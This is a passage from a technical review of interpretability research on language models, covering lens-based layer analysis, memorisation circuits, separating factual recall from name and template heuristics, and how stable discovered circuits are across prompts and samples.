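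One objection is that the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may default to common words when an activation contains little useful information. The logit lens, which has no such training, instead produces mostly rare tokens in the early layers.

The team first showed that the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. This doesn't answer the objection, because a lens that returned the model's average output for every passage would pass too. They then trained a new lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective reduced by a factor of 1,000, and it still ranked "the" first very often in the early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers treat "the" as a candidate to accept or reject. Anthropic's researchers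 also found that a constant was behind the tuned lens's early advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is another reason for caution.

The team then compared different kinds of predicted words. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Punctuation and prepositions also reached it early. Some of this follows from the first result, because if the lens usually ranks "the" first in the early layers, "the" will reach the top rank early whenever it is the answer. The order also held when the team measured the last time a token entered the top ranks, but a default that happens to be right would also enter early and stay there.

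For facts, they used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which the model should continue with "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token takes the most layers, probably because it has to identify the place, whereas "York" is easy to guess after "New". Single-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. A difference in depth between "Paris" and "New York" may therefore reflect how the tokenizer splits the names.

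The clearest causal evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers. In multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the permitted letters reaching the top ranks by about the middle of the model, and the later layers then selected one of them. To test this without the lens, the team took the activation at the answer position in a film-review task and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice run. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers. Evidently, the type of answer had been fixed at that position by the later layers.

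The layer of this change matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B the lens placed it too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top-ranked words. The team also cites early-exit tests, which compare the prediction from an intermediate layer with the final one. These tests use the tuned lens to decode the intermediate layer, so they are not independent evidence. The patching supports the account of multiple-choice questions, but the evidence for early guesses in ordinary text still comes mainly from the lens.

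### Starting and continuing a memorised text

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the components that make GPT-Neo-125M recite memorized text. They selected 4,047 passages, out of about 16 million Wikipedia passages in the model's training data, for which the model could reproduce the second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They then shortened each prompt until the model's continuation differed from the original text.

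This gave them two contrasts. To study how recitation starts, they used openings that stopped just short of triggering it. After an opening that introduced a South Korean fencer, for example, the model predicted "who", but the memorised text had a full stop. They paired this with a similar but unmemorised passage about a sprinter, after which the model did predict a full stop. To study how recitation continues, they kept the opening the same and added either the memorised token or the one the model preferred. "Marek is a Polish weightlifter." leads back to the memorised "He", while "Marek is a Polish weightlifter who" leads away from the memorised text.

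Lasy and colleagues found a circuit of 141 connections (0.43 percent of the model) for starting recitation and one of only 14 for continuing it. Both had faithfulness scores of at least 0.95. When they patched the larger circuit in the continuing task, the model's accuracy on the memorised token fell from 97 to about 13 percent, as low as when they changed the whole input. The smaller circuit transferred poorly to the starting task, with a score of 0.41. They conclude that components that can start recitation can also sustain it, but not the reverse.

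Stopping recitation was easier than causing it. On web text from Common Crawl, patching the smaller circuit to stop recitation cut accuracy on the memorised token from 90.5 to 4.5 percent. Patching to cause recitation raised accuracy from 5.2 to 23.8 percent according to the main text, but only to 8.2 percent according to the appendix.

The contrasts may have a simpler explanation than memorisation. In the continuing task, the two prompts end in different tokens, and "He" is a natural next word after a full stop whether or not the model has memorised the passage. Fourteen connections may be enough to pass on what the last token was. In the starting task, the circuit may partly reflect a preference for a full stop over "who". The circuits also failed when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages, and the smaller circuit grew from 14 connections to 78 when they measured the memorised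 token's logit instead of accuracy. The team were sceptical of such a small circuit, and they tested only one small model. Looking for a "memorisation circuit" in other models would be premature on this evidence.

### Matching prompts on confidence

Both comparisons of memorised text with other text would be stronger if the model were equally confident about the two kinds of text. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher measures the layer at which each answer reaches the last token for 20 memorised phrases and 20 facts.

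| Confidence in the answer | Memorised phrases | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 prompts, average layer 12 | 4 prompts, average layer 12 |
| Low | 4 prompts, average layer 28 | 16 prompts, average layer 28 |
| All | Average layer 15.2 | Average layer 24.8 |

The overall averages for phrases and facts differ by almost ten layers, but there is no difference when the model is equally confident in both. A researcher can detect this by pairing each phrase with a fact whose answer has a similar probability and comparing only within pairs.

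Matching on probability alone isn't enough, because an answer with a probability of 0.5 may have one rival that also has 0.5, or fifty rivals with 0.01 each. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3.8 bits in the second, and the logit difference from the strongest rival is 0 in the first and 3.9 in the second. Near certainty, large differences in logits also produce only tiny differences in probability. It is therefore better to match on the answer's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on entropy. The pairs should then be checked for similarity in the answer's word class, frequency and number of tokens, and in the distance from subject to blank.

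Matching this closely discards many prompts, and the ones that remain may be unusual. Facts that the model predicts as confidently as the next token of "From Wikipedia, the free" will mostly be famous ones, which it may have memorised as sentences. If too few pairs remain, the researcher can keep all the prompts and plot the layer against confidence for each group. Patching needs particular care with low-confidence pairs because faithfulness and similar scores become unstable when the effect to be restored is small.

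Matching on confidence can also remove part of what the researcher wants to study. If memorisation works by making one continuation overwhelmingly likely, then comparing phrases and facts at equal confidence excludes that effect. Reporting both unmatched and matched results lets readers see the overall difference between phrases and facts, and how much of it remains at equal confidence.

### What is lost by keeping only correct answers

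Discarding the prompts that the model gets wrong makes sense for patching, and it also avoids having to distinguish wrong answers from continuations that don't attempt an answer. After "The capital of USA is", for example, a model might continue with "New York" or with "the best city in the world".

But the prompts that pass the filter tend to have famous subjects, common answers and confident predictions, so a result about "factual recall" may apply only to easy facts. The filter can also create spurious patterns. If a model gets a fact right either because the subject is famous or because the answer is common, then the obscure subjects that pass the filter will mostly have common answers. A researcher might conclude that the model processes obscure subjects differently, when the real difference is in the answers. And since a confident, correct answer may rest on a heuristic, some of the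 remaining prompts may not involve recall at all.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the filter left very different samples. For the first token of three-token answers, 98 prompts remained for GPT-2 XL and 409 for Pythia-6.9B, so the two models' averages are taken over different sets of facts. Samples also differ within a model. For two-token answers, Pythia-6.9B had 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second, which could explain some of the difference in depth between the two tokens. Comparing the tokens only on facts where both are correct would remove this problem.

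The team also examined wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to decide whether each one was an attempt at a fact and where it ended. Later tokens still generally appeared in earlier layers than the first. But longer answers needed more layers than single-token ones only when the recall was correct. The team suggest that producing the first token of a wrong fact may take less computation. The wrong answers might also have been more common names, which the comparison didn't control for.

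A researcher can keep the wrong answers as a separate group and trace the token the model predicted. If correct and wrong answers show the same pattern, it probably reflects how the model produces an answer of that type, not how it retrieves a true one. The causal-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL included a brief look at invented facts, and their traces closely resembled those of real ones. When comparing models, the researcher should also report how many prompts each model got right and repeat the analysis on those they all got right.

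## Telling recalled facts from heuristics and guesses

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the children's author was born, or only that people with names like hers tend to come from Sweden. The answer is correct either way, so measuring accuracy can't show which the model learned. This matters when a researcher traces the prediction through the network, because they might be tracing either a stored fact or a heuristic that matches names with countries.

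### What the localisation studies counted as recall

Meng and colleagues claim that the middle MLP sublayers recall facts at the subject's last token. They base this on causal traces of GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Adding noise to the subject lowered the correct object's mean probability from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. They restored ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so the result points to a band of layers rather than a single layer.

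Geva and colleagues, who emphasized the lower MLP sublayers and attention more, also used only prompts that the model completed correctly. Both teams treated a correct completion as recall.

Some of Meng and colleagues' own examples suggest this was too generous. In their trace for where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame", which would make most readers think of France. In another trace, the model answered with low confidence that someone played the piano, and seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt.

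### Sorting predictions before tracing them

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting predictions by their likely origin before studying them. The procedure, PrISM, has to be run separately for each model because models differ in what they have learned. It covers seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and *capital of*.

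1. The researcher puts a subject into every ParaRel template for the relation and records the model's three most probable next tokens for each wording.
2. Predictions of the wrong type, such as "the" after "was born in", are discarded. For real subjects, a prediction has the right type if it is the correct object of at least one fact in LAMA with the same relation.
3. The researcher counts how many wordings have the same prediction in their top three. Five or more make it confident, and a prediction that appears for only one wording is a candidate guess. Anything in between is left out.
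4. Three filters look for cues that could have produced the prediction without knowledge of the subject.
5. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 serves as an estimate of whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact. The dividing line is 1,000.

The overlap filter checks whether the prediction repeats part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The name filter gives the model the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same prompt with "city" in place of "country", and flags the original prediction if it is among the top ten answers. The template filter replaces the subject with a word such as "She" or "It" and again checks whether the original prediction is in the top ten.

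These rules give four cases, shown here with GPT-2 XL's predictions.

| Case | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic continuation | The text does not call for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guess | Right type, but in the top three for only one wording; few page views | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristic | Confident, about an invented subject, with exactly one kind of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
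| Exact recall | Confident and correct, with no cue found; many page views | "Palermo is the capital of" → "Sicily" |

The threshold of five is stricter for some relations than for others. Place of birth has five templates, so a prediction must appear in the top three for all of them. Country of origin has sixteen, so five of them, fewer than a third, are enough. Because any of the top three counts, a prediction can also be classed as exact recall even though the model would have written something else.

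Invented names give the cleanest examples of heuristics. No model can have memorised the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from something else. For the relations about people, Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names. They removed any that exactly matched a Wikidata entry.

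A model given an invented name may still recall facts about a real person with the same surname. GPT-2 XL connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

The four groups also differ in ways other than how the model produced its answer. The exact-recall prompts are about well-known subjects, while the heuristic prompts use names that were not in the model's training data. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall group has 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts. Llama 2 7B has 5,481 prompts about 580 facts, and Llama 2 13B has slightly more of both. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from how common the names are in the training data, or from a small set of unusual facts.

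### How many CounterFact answers look like recall

Saynova and colleagues also audited 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the kind of sample that both localisation studies used. Using filters, they found a possible heuristic in 510 of the prompts: a template cue in 335, a name cue in 155 and both in 20. In 365 prompts, some of them among those 510, the subject had too few page views for memorisation to be likely.

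| Page views of the subject | Cue found | No cue found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 |
| More than 1,000 | 338 | 478 |

The page-view counts leave out 28 prompts. Only the 478 prompts in the last cell, about 40 percent of the sample, look like exact recall, and some of those may be guesses. The sample has one wording per fact, so the audit couldn't test whether an answer recurred across different wordings.

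The other 60 percent could still be recall, because a cue makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that the model used it. If a model has memorised that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, the name filter will still flag the answer, because her name sounds Swedish. The filter flagged the great majority of the 205 prompts it applied to, as one would expect if most people's names fit where they come from.

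There is better evidence that the template cues matter. Adding noise to the subject should make the correct answer less likely if the prediction depends on the subject, but in 22 prompts it made the answer more likely. Of these, 18 had a template cue. In another 37 prompts, the noise removed less than 40 percent of the answer's probability. Some of these prompts give the answer away, as "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice" does with "hockey". Across the whole sample, the answer tended to lose less probability in prompts with a template cue (correlation −0.41).

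Some of the problem comes from how Meng and colleagues collected their prompts. They let GPT-2 XL continue each template until it named the correct object, then used all the text before the object as the prompt. This made the prompts more fluent, but eight of the audited prompts contain the word "not". One is "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", and the answer counted as correct is "medicine".

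### What tracing finds in each case

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts for each case and expressed each effect as a share of the probability that the noise removed. They also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, including the approximate size of the largest fall in the prediction's probability for each kind of blocking.

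| Case | Where restoring activations helped | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP sublayers at the subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guess | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | No decisive position | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Generic continuation | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

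The exact-recall results support Meng and colleagues' claim about the middle MLP sublayers more clearly than the original sample did. None of the other cases showed this pattern. The causal traces for the two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions. Geva and colleagues' figures of up to 60 percent and 35–45 percent lie between those for exact recall and those for guesses. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the earlier sample mixed exact recall with guesses.

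They then traced a deliberate mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. On average, the middle MLP sublayers at the subject's last token again appeared decisive, although two thirds of the prompts did not show this when studied separately. A researcher who saw only the average could conclude that the model was recalling facts for every prompt.

Averaging raw probabilities makes this worse. Suppose restoring the middle MLP sublayers regains 30 percentage points for an exact-recall prompt, where the model is confident, and 1 point each for a heuristic and a guess. In an equal mixture of the three, the average is $(30 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 10.7$ points, which looks like a substantial effect for the whole sample. In the real mixture, expressing effects as shares reduced the peak but did not remove it.

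The mixture shows that the average pattern can't establish what the individual prompts have in common. Saynova and colleagues say it does not prove that Meng and colleagues' sample had the same composition.

The heuristic result has a similar problem. If "Ukraine" comes from the sound of "Serok Nuvrome", information about the name must reach the end of the prompt, yet blocking attention to the name had little effect. When the team separated the two main kinds of cue, blocking attention to the subject raised the prediction's probability for template cues and lowered it slightly for name cues, so the two effects partly cancel in the combined figure. The small effect for name cues remains unexplained, though the information may travel through the words in between or over more layers than the experiment blocked at once.

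The team also trained a small classifier to identify the case from the causal-tracing effects alone. For GPT-2 XL, it was right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It classified 227 of 250 generic continuations correctly, but only 138 of 250 guesses. This confirms that the groups differ inside the model, but the classifier may have relied on how famous the subjects were or how confident the predictions were.

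### Where the sorting can fail

The filters miss some heuristics. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which no filter found a cue. The model can't have recalled these answers, because there was no fact to recall. More than half of the predictions were about invented capitals. The name filter doesn't apply to capitals, although a town's name can suggest a country just as a person's can. PrISM leaves these predictions out of the heuristic group, but similar ones about real subjects could enter the exact-recall group. For example, "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", completed with "Singapore", counts as exact recall even though Ong is a common surname there.

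The results also change with the probability of the prediction. Saynova and colleagues drew their main samples from the most probable predictions in each group. When they repeated the tracing with the least probable ones, the last token of the prompt had larger effects. Either the paraphrase test is an imperfect measure of confidence, or models process likely and unlikely answers differently. The team used only English templates that begin with the subject or mention it before the answer, so the findings may not extend to other languages or sentence structures.

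Wikipedia page views are a rough substitute for how often a fact appeared in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on how common the subject is and, for less usual names, also on how common the name is. A prompt that uses "Astrid Ericsson", Astrid Lindgren's birth name, might therefore fail even though both names lead to the same popular page.

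### Newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the localisation experiments on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, as in earlier work, early MLP sublayers had large effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention sublayers had the larger effects.

Two of the three tests support the Qwen result. Restoring activations and switching off sublayers both pointed to attention, but returning attention outputs to their corrupted values hardly reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues think this last test failed to suppress attention fully. They also used 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts per model without separating recalled facts from answers based on cues. The different pattern in Qwen could therefore mean that it recalls facts differently, or that more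 of its correct answers came from cues.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this distinction more closely by examining wrong answers in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For example, a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is strongly associated with Obama because the two names often appear together.

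In one study, researchers gave each model 12,293 prompts and blocked attention to the subject of each prompt. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if this changed the next-token distribution more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. This is partly by definition, because the team had selected these errors for their dependence on attention to the subject. More independent evidence is that altering the activations at the subject had similar effects in both groups. The team then tested whether various measures could distinguish errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for LLaMA-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

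| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Trained probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |

So page views and confidence can help to identify answers that have little to do with the subject, but they can't distinguish a recalled fact from a strong association with the same subject. PrISM would exclude "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace only because it is wrong, and would not exclude a correct answer that came from such an association. Cheang and colleagues have the same problem, because they count every correct answer as a recalled fact.

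Agreement between paraphrases has a similar limit, because some errors recur however the question is phrased. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes these from errors that a change of wording can correct. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, show how training can produce the recurring errors. They trained small models on profiles of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birth city. As this link grew stronger, the models made confident errors that fitted the surname, and measures such as entropy and trained probes became much worse at detecting them.

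Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The more often the entities in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more consistently the models repeated the answer, even when it was wrong. This is a looser measure than a controlled surname, since entities linked by true facts also tend to appear together. Still, a recurring answer from a current model is poor evidence of recall unless the researcher has ruled out such associations.

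Newer models still use name cues. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people by ethnicity equally accurately whether or not their surnames were on a US Census list. A model that relied on memorised names should have done worse on the unlisted ones. Names can even override the prompt. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a prompt stated that a man called Li Wei lived in Russia, but Mistral-7B-v0.2 answered based on the cultural origin of his name.

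A model may also draw inferences from a name by associating it with a famous person who shares it. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this association to predict nationality. The method avoids some errors that come from how a name looks, but it fails when the famous person has a different nationality, as when it labeled a Mexican man Chilean. These errors resemble the "Nina Schopenhauer" case, and an invented-name control will miss them unless the researcher also checks for well-known people with similar names.

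### Checking one birthplace prompt

The following results for "Astrid Lindgren was born in" are invented, but the checks are those of PrISM.

| Check | What the researcher runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type and recurrence | All five birthplace templates | "Sweden" is in the top three every time |
| Overlap | A comparison of "Sweden" with the name | No shared text |
| Name | "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" | "Sweden" ranks first |
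| Template | "She was born in" and "He was born in" | "Sweden" is outside the top ten |
| Page views | Views of her Wikipedia page in 2019 | Well above 1,000 |

PrISM would leave this prompt out because the name cue disqualifies it as exact recall, and it can't be a heuristic example because Lindgren is a real person. To see how much the name could contribute, the researcher can run the same prompt with ten invented Swedish names. If "Sweden" has a probability of 0.50 after "Astrid Lindgren" and averages 0.40 after the invented names, the name alone could account for most of that probability. The model may also have recalled the fact, but the researcher can't tell from this prompt.

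Asking for a city is a better test because Lindgren was born in Vimmerby, a small town that few people would guess from a Swedish name. The researcher uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in the city of" and multiplies the token probabilities if the tokenizer splits "Vimmerby". Suppose "Vimmerby" has a probability of 0.20 after "Astrid Lindgren" and 0.0005 after the invented names. It is then 400 times as likely after her name, and the sound of the name is unlikely to explain that difference.

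If the model doesn't produce "Vimmerby", it might still have stored the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for this by supplying the first token of the correct answer and checking whether the model can finish it. The control supplies first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. Without that control, a correct completion might only mean that few other place names begin the way "Vimmerby" does.

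A high probability for "Vimmerby" could still come from a general association, since the town has a theme park devoted to Lindgren's books. The researcher can test this by changing only the relation, to "Astrid Lindgren died in the city of". If "Vimmerby" remains just as likely, the model links her to the town but may not have learned that she was born there. If its probability falls sharply, recall of her birthplace becomes a much better explanation. Predicting "Stockholm", the correct answer, would be weaker evidence that the model recalls where she died, because Stockholm is an easy guess for almost any Swede.

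## Testing whether a finding survives other wordings

The paraphrase sets of Elazar and colleagues test whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes. A finding about the model's internal computation needs a separate test, because a model can compute the same answer in different ways. Suppose a researcher finds that six attention heads bring "Paris" to the end of "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model may also predict "Paris" after "To climb the Eiffel Tower, she bought a ticket to" but use other heads to do so. Most evidence comes from studies of circuits, because a researcher can find a circuit for each wording and compare them.

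### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers treat the model as a graph of connected components, mainly attention heads and MLP sublayers. Each component can read what all the earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so the graph has on the order of 10,000 connections in GPT-2 small and a million in Llama-3.1-8B. A typical search has five steps.

1. The researcher writes pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and chooses a measure $M$, such as the logit difference.
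2. For each pair, the researcher estimates how much $M$ would change if a single connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt. This estimate is the connection's score.
3. The researcher averages each connection's scores over all the pairs.
4. The connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit, and the researcher removes any that lead nowhere.
5. To test the circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt again while holding every connection outside the circuit at its corrupted value.

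Faithfulness compares the result of the last step with the full model:

$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This has the same form as the score for activation patching. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone reaches 2.9, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a value above 1 means it favours the right answer more strongly.

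Most searches estimate the connections' scores from gradients, as attribution patching does for activations. The most common method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a^k$ is one number in the activation that a connection carries at step $k$, and $g^k$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to it, the score is

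$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation moves a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each gradient by how far the activation moves:

$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, while the weighted version gives 1.8. The weighted score is more accurate because most of the activation's change happened while it still affected the measure.

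### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, they have 180 different connections in total, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. If they shared half their connections, the overlap would be 50/150, or 0.33, which is lower than many readers would expect. The overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, and a circuit of 50 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 500 has an overlap with it of only 0.10. Comparisons are therefore easiest to interpret when the circuits are the same size.

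### The indirect-object task

The standard test case for circuits is the two-name task that Haklay and colleagues used in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Both names are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact, and "John" is a natural wrong answer to use in the logit difference. A corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Anna", which removes the clue that the bag isn't for John.

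Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Some of its heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads in response steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit therefore seemed to follow a simple procedure of listing the names, removing any that occur twice, and outputting what is left.

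Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail. One kind inserts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so removing the repeated names leaves none. A longer version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. For each kind of prompt, the team compared the logit differences of the full model and the original circuit, calculating faithfulness as the ratio of the two without subtracting a corrupted value.

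| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still preferred "Mary" but became less certain, while the circuit stayed as confident as before. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to how researchers test circuits. Fixing every connection outside the circuit cut off the information about the repeated "Mary", so the heads that detect repetition received information only about "John". In the full model, these heads receive information about both repeated names. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer would have concluded that it worked on all three prompts, although it no longer described what the model was doing.

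The team then looked for circuits for the changed prompts. Both circuits contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original. One added 10 connections and the other added 20, all carrying information from the repeated "Mary", so the overlaps with the original were 110/120 (0.92) and 110/130 (0.85). This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses its components when such a sentence grows longer. The team built the new circuits largely by adding paths to the old one, which favours high overlap, but they also tested the other attention heads and found no new name-movers.

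### New samples and new templates

A circuit can also change when the wording stays the same. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They reran EAP-IG and related methods on data they had resampled from the original prompts, on new prompts from the same source, and on paraphrases. They also varied the settings of the search. Their tasks were the indirect-object task, agreement between subject and verb, and completing a year, as in the prompts about wars that Haklay and colleagues used. (They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.)

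The circuits often differed substantially, even when the team had only resampled the data. If two samples with the same wording produce circuits with an overlap of 0.5, then an overlap of 0.5 between two wordings is no evidence that the wording matters. Some of the instability probably came from the selection rule. The search started with 30 connections and added more, up to 2,000, until they formed a complete path from input to output, so the circuits could differ in size. A difference in size lowers the Jaccard index even when one circuit contains the other.

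Wu and colleagues kept the target size fixed. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits, treating each template separately. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, their weighted scores produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. These circuits were about as faithful as the EAP-IG circuits. Better scoring can therefore reduce the variation between samples.

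The circuit found for a task can depend on the template used to write the prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared connections between them. The team also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on the indirect-object and year-completion tasks.

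From this they conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because no one can test every possible template. They also describe a practical risk. In one case, they tried to change the model's behaviour on a different prompt using a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model then favoured singular verbs.

The templates may explain part of the separation. They are different sentence structures rather than paraphrases, and the word that determines the verb can be in different places. "The book from the tables" needs a singular verb because of "book", so information about "book" has to travel to the end of the prompt. In "The books that the table", the verb agrees with "table", which is the last word. The corrupted prompt, "The books that the tables", changes only this word, so every earlier activation is the same in both runs. A search would probably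 select different connections for these two sentences even if the model applied the same rule to both. A stricter test would keep the relevant noun in the same place and change the words around it.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make claims about circuits more precise, but a circuit would then work on its whole task by definition. Researchers would still have to find out which ordinary wordings belong to that set.

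### One circuit for each prompt

The indirect-object task is a cleaner test, because swapping the two names at the start barely changes the meaning. "Mary" is the expected next word after both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, such as sentences that start with "While" or "Then".

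Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly. Their method starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right name. When one of these is an attention head, the method looks for the earlier contributions that made it attend where it did, by removing contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats this further back in the network. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It defines each connection by both the component that influences a head and the direction in the activation through which it does so. They call the contribution along that direction a signal.

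In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters according to the order of the names, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording. The results differed even though the models are similar in size, so a researcher can't assume that a prompt change that is harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

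Franco and colleagues then examined a name-mover head in GPT-2 small that belongs to the circuits for both name orders. The signals it received in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions, a difference that a comparison of only the lists of heads would have missed. When "Mary" came after "John", four earlier heads marked "Mary" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When "Mary" came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structures.

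The descriptions are less certain than the clusters. A language model both wrote the descriptions and judged whether they fit. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the signals passed a statistical test of fit, compared with only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

The team found a similar pattern across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components to complete versions of the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits clustered first by sentence template and then, within each template, by language.

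### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A circuit found from pooled wordings can have a high faithfulness score even if the wordings use different connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found this when they combined two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other listed which item was in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and had the model complete "Box D contains the". They found circuits from each task alone and from an equal mixture, each time keeping the top 5 percent of connections.

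| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

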